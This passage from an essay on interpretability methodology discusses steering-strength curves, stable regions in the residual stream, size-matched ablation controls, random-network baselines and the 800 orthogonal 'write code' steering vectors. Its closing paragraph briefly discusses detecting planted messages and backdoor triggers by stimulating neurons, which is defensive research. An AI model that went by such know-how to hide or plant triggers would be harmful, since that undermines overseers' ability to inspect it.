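| 5 | 5.7% | 93.9% | 0.4% |

The direction favours "glad" at every strength, but a researcher who tested only a strength of 5 would conclude that it suppresses the word. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that the probabilities of most tokens in a simplified language model follow such a curve, with a single peak whose position depends on the prompt. However, the average probability of the stimulated concept's tokens keeps rising in an S-shape. They saw mostly the same patterns in eleven real language models, except in some cases where punctuation took over the output.

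They also worked out what happens at extreme strengths in a real transformer. If v is the direction, added at every position, and W_U is the unembedding, the logits approach

    W_U · LayerNorm(v)

whatever the prompt was. This is the same expression that VocabProj computes from the weights. Very strong stimulation therefore ends up showing only what the direction itself contributes to the logits, because it drowns out the prompt and the responses of later layers. It also makes the context premise look true for a trivial reason. A neutral phrase and a real question will give the same output under strong enough stimulation, even if the unit has quite different effects on them at natural strengths.

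Within a moderate range, the curve can be simple. In a case study of Llama 3.1 8B, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a straight line fitted the response well for all five moral concepts it tested. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes three points on its curves: the strengths at which behaviour changes, steering works best, and the output collapses.

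Even partial collapse can distort the measurements. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) stimulated directions for gratitude and for a feeling of lacking control. At the highest strength, only 72% and 77% of the answers were usable, so the results there cover only those answers. Pinto excluded one case in which the effect rose nearly to its maximum and then vanished as the model's output broke down. A curve fitted to data that included the breakdown put the halfway point much higher in the agent setting than in chat, but the raw data put it lower.

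### What counts as a natural strength

In the experiment on gratitude and control, the models were also given ordinary prompts meant to induce the same feelings, so the effects of stimulation can be compared with those of the prompts. The weakest stimulation had less effect than the prompt for gratitude but more for lack of control. The same nominal strength can therefore be too weak for one direction and too strong for another.

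The size of a perturbation can also be compared with the distance between real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) perturbed the residual stream at layer 6 by lengths of up to 101, and reports a mean distance of 81.59 between two real activations at that layer. That is too large a limit for a perturbation along a single direction, because natural differences are spread over many directions. If they were spread evenly over GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, two activations would typically differ by only about 81.59/√768, or 2.9, along each one. They aren't spread evenly, so it is better to record the unit's own activations on a large amount of text.

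Even an accurate range doesn't show what the unit contributes at its usual level. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* cites a 2024 finding by Jack Lindsey that ablating an SAE feature affected a model's performance much more than doubling the feature's activation, although both change the activation by the same amount. The effect of raising a unit's activation can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of ablating it.

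### Stable regions

Weak stimulation has the opposite problem, because a network may barely respond to small changes. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last token's activation after the first layer, moved it gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on another, and measured how far the final state moved. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as the last word.

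For unrelated prompts, the final state hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions where the output is nearly constant. For similar prompts, the change was more gradual, which they took to mean that both prompts lay in the same region. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, while models with random weights responded almost linearly.

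A stable region can hide a unit's effect. If the blank input puts the network in the middle of a region and an ordinary input puts it near an edge, the same stimulation may have a large effect on the ordinary input and none on the blank one. As with a thresholded unit, the remedy is to increase the strength of the stimulation until it has an effect, then check whether that strength occurs naturally.

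The 2024 study found similar behaviour in several model families but named Gemma as an exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured such plateaus in Gemma 2 9B and five other models. They rotated an activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed so that a change in length couldn't explain the result, and recorded the angle at which the later layers began to respond strongly.

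They wanted to know whether networks respond more readily to meaningful directions than to mixtures of them. Let s₁ and s₂ be the amounts of two directions in a mixture, each as a fraction of the amount that ends the plateau by itself. They fitted the exponent p in

    s₁^p + s₂^p = 1

If p is 2, mixtures are as effective as pure directions, and each part of an even mixture is at 0.71 of its own threshold when the plateau ends. If p is 2.4, each part has to reach 0.75, so the mixture has to be about 6% larger. In Gemma 2 9B, the average exponent p was 2.42 for directions computed from contrasting prompts, 2.28 for SAE features, and 2.21 for directions learned by Mack and Turner's method. It was between 2.03 and 2.05 for three kinds of control.

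The difference is small but consistent, and the contrast directions gave similar results in all six models. The strictest control used averages of differences between randomly paired texts, which resemble the contrast directions in everything but meaning. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that a direction with a high exponent isn't necessarily a feature. In preliminary experiments, searches for high exponents also found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features.

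### Comparing with an arbitrary change

A network may react to a disturbance because of its size or location, regardless of what the disturbance represents, so Ferrando and colleagues compared their visual features with random directions of the same length. Ablation needs such controls too, because replacing a unit's output with its mean also shifts the network's state by some amount.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on image classifiers. MambaVision combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the patches of an image in sequence. Mean ablation replaces a block's output x with its mean output x̄, which is the same as adding x̄ − x to the residual stream. As a control, they shuffled the entries of this vector before adding it. The shuffled vector has the same length and is added at the same place,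 but it no longer matches what the block computed.

They ran both versions on 50,000 images in three sizes of MambaVision and in two attention-only models, Swin-T and DeiT-Small. The content effect is the accuracy lost under ablation minus the accuracy lost under the control. The last column compares the typical size of this effect with the typical damage from ablation, corrected for noise. A value of 0 would mean that shuffled changes do the same damage as real ones in every block.

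| Model | Average accuracy lost per block (points) | Blocks with a clear content effect | Content effect relative to damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 2 of 12 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 1 of 15 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

In MambaVision, ablating one block mostly measured how sensitive the network was to changes at that point. Changes of about the same relative size lowered performance by 0.58 points at one block and 0.08 at another. However, the damage was so small that a content effect could hardly have been large. Relative to the damage, MambaVision's content effects were comparable to Swin-T's.

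The blocks' content mattered much more when Kousar and Zia removed many blocks together. Ablating all six attention blocks in MambaVision-T lowered the score by 20.6 points, while shuffled changes to the same blocks lowered it by 7.8, even when the shuffling preserved the alignment between the changes. Removing a single unit can therefore do no more harm than an arbitrary change because other units make up for its loss.

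The control can also do too much damage. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation only 1.4, perhaps because shuffling moved large values into entries that are normally small. Reversing the signs of randomly chosen entries, a check that leaves every entry's size unchanged, gave nearly the same results as shuffling in MambaVision-T. The estimate also needs more than one random control. For the first block of Swin-T, the estimated content effect was 1.65 points with one shuffle but 0.32 with the average of ten.

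### Running the analysis on an untrained network

Random directions test whether a particular direction matters, while applying the method to a network that has learned nothing tests the method as a whole. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using a standard analysis, they found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because they ran many comparisons without correcting for their number.

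The paper gives a similar example with a BERT model whose weights were random. Some of its internal activity correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict whether a review was positive better than chance. A correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove the correlations, but it wouldn't account for the probe's success, since even random weights pass on information about which words a review contains. The paper also cites work in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in random transformers and causal methods produced explanations of random networks.

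The remedy is to check whether the result is clearly stronger in the trained network than in random ones. The stable regions pass this test because they were absent before training. Makelov and colleagues' direction in the feed-forward block fails it, because they found an even stronger one by search after randomising the weights.

These controls can take little compute, because a researcher can randomise one block or rotate the activations at one layer without training anything. If the real result beats all of 20 random versions, the probability of that by chance is 1/21, or just under 5%. For the white-image experiment, a researcher could randomise the encoder layers after the stimulated one and see whether the descriptions get worse. If they stayed good, that would suggest they don't depend on what those layers learned.

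### More than 800 directions that make a model write code

An effect can pass the comparison with random directions without identifying a unique unit. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a post from a 2024 research programme that Alex Turner helped to supervise, starts from a direction that Mack and Turner's method had found in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. Adding this direction at layer 8 made the model answer in Python code. The post then uses gradient descent to look for other directions that produce the same average state at layer 16, each at right angles to the original and to all those already found.

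The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so there can be at most 2,048 such directions. Well over 800 of them made the model write code, mostly in Python. For roughly the first 700, the model's next-token predictions were almost the same as with the original direction. The directions also worked on other prompts.

The average of the first 20 directions did not produce code. If each direction produced code because it had the same small overlap with a single code direction that the later layers respond to, their average would have that overlap too and should also produce code. The later layers must therefore respond to these directions in a more complicated way.

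The original direction had a length of 7, while the others were much longer. When the author shortened some of them to 7, the model stopped writing code and answered as usual. The longer directions may therefore work only by pushing the network into states it doesn't normally enter, which would violate the range premise. But the author didn't penalise length during the search, so shorter directions that work might also exist.

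The post also suggests that the model has many copies of common concepts so that it can use the one that interferes least with whatever else it is representing. The same search found fewer close matches for directions that made the model talk like an alien species or pose science problems, which are presumably less common in its training data. The author doubts that a model would need 800 copies of one concept, and thinks none of the explanations is fully correct.

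Each of these directions supports the claim that adding it makes the model write code, but none of them alone supports the claim that it is how the model represents code. The problem also arises with directions of ordinary strength. Braun computed directions for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, and they pointed different ways but worked about equally well. To test the last premise and find out which directions the model uses, the post suggests having it write code normally and checking whether any of them is strongly active.

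### Predicting which inputs activate the unit

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* adopts a criterion, which it takes from Freiesleben, for when part of a model represents a concept. The part must activate when the concept appears in the input, and manipulating it must change the role that the concept plays in the model's predictions. Stimulation on a blank input addresses only the second condition. A prediction about new inputs can test the first:

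1. Use the result on the blank input to write down which ordinary inputs should activate the unit.
2. Collect new inputs that fit the description, along with similar ones that don't.
3. Record the unit's activation on both, and check whether it reaches the strength used in the experiment.
4. Ablate the unit on the inputs that activate it, and check whether the expected effect disappears.

For the unit that seemed to promote talk of travel, similar inputs might include text about maps or hotels. The third step matters because a unit might activate on the right text but at only a tenth of the strength that produced the effect. The fourth step connects the two halves of the criterion, although self-repair can hide the unit's contribution.

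A common way to score descriptions works much like the first three steps. A language model uses the description to predict how active the unit will be on new text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Random text works poorly for rarely active units, because the sample may contain nothing that activates them. Text written to fit the description avoids this problem but can't show what else activates the unit, so a large, varied sample is also necessary.

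The prediction may also fail because a unit's inputs and outputs often differ in meaning. Someone who predicts inputs only from the output should therefore include plausible causes of that output among them, and treat a failure as evidence against the predicted inputs rather than against the measured effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used such predictions to activate some "dead" features, though mostly with unnatural prompts.

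### Working without ordinary inputs

A researcher with no ordinary inputs can still fully test whether a perturbation has a larger effect on the blank input than an arbitrary change would, because comparisons with random directions and randomised networks don't require ordinary inputs. Trying several artificial contexts can show that the context premise is false, but not that it is true.

Testing the range premise requires some natural data, but not necessarily examples of the behaviour being studied. Unrelated text is enough to show how large activations usually are at that layer, and often how large the unit's own activations get. If the unit never activates on that text, its natural range remains unknown. The last premise can't be tested without ordinary inputs, so a researcher who has none must find or write some.

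Some conclusions don't require all four premises. If an examiner stimulates a model and it produces a planted message, the examiner has learned that the model can produce that message, even if the stimulation was unnaturally strong. To claim that some input triggers the message, the examiner has to find such an input, as Liu, Lee and colleagues did when they reconstructed patches from suspicious neurons.
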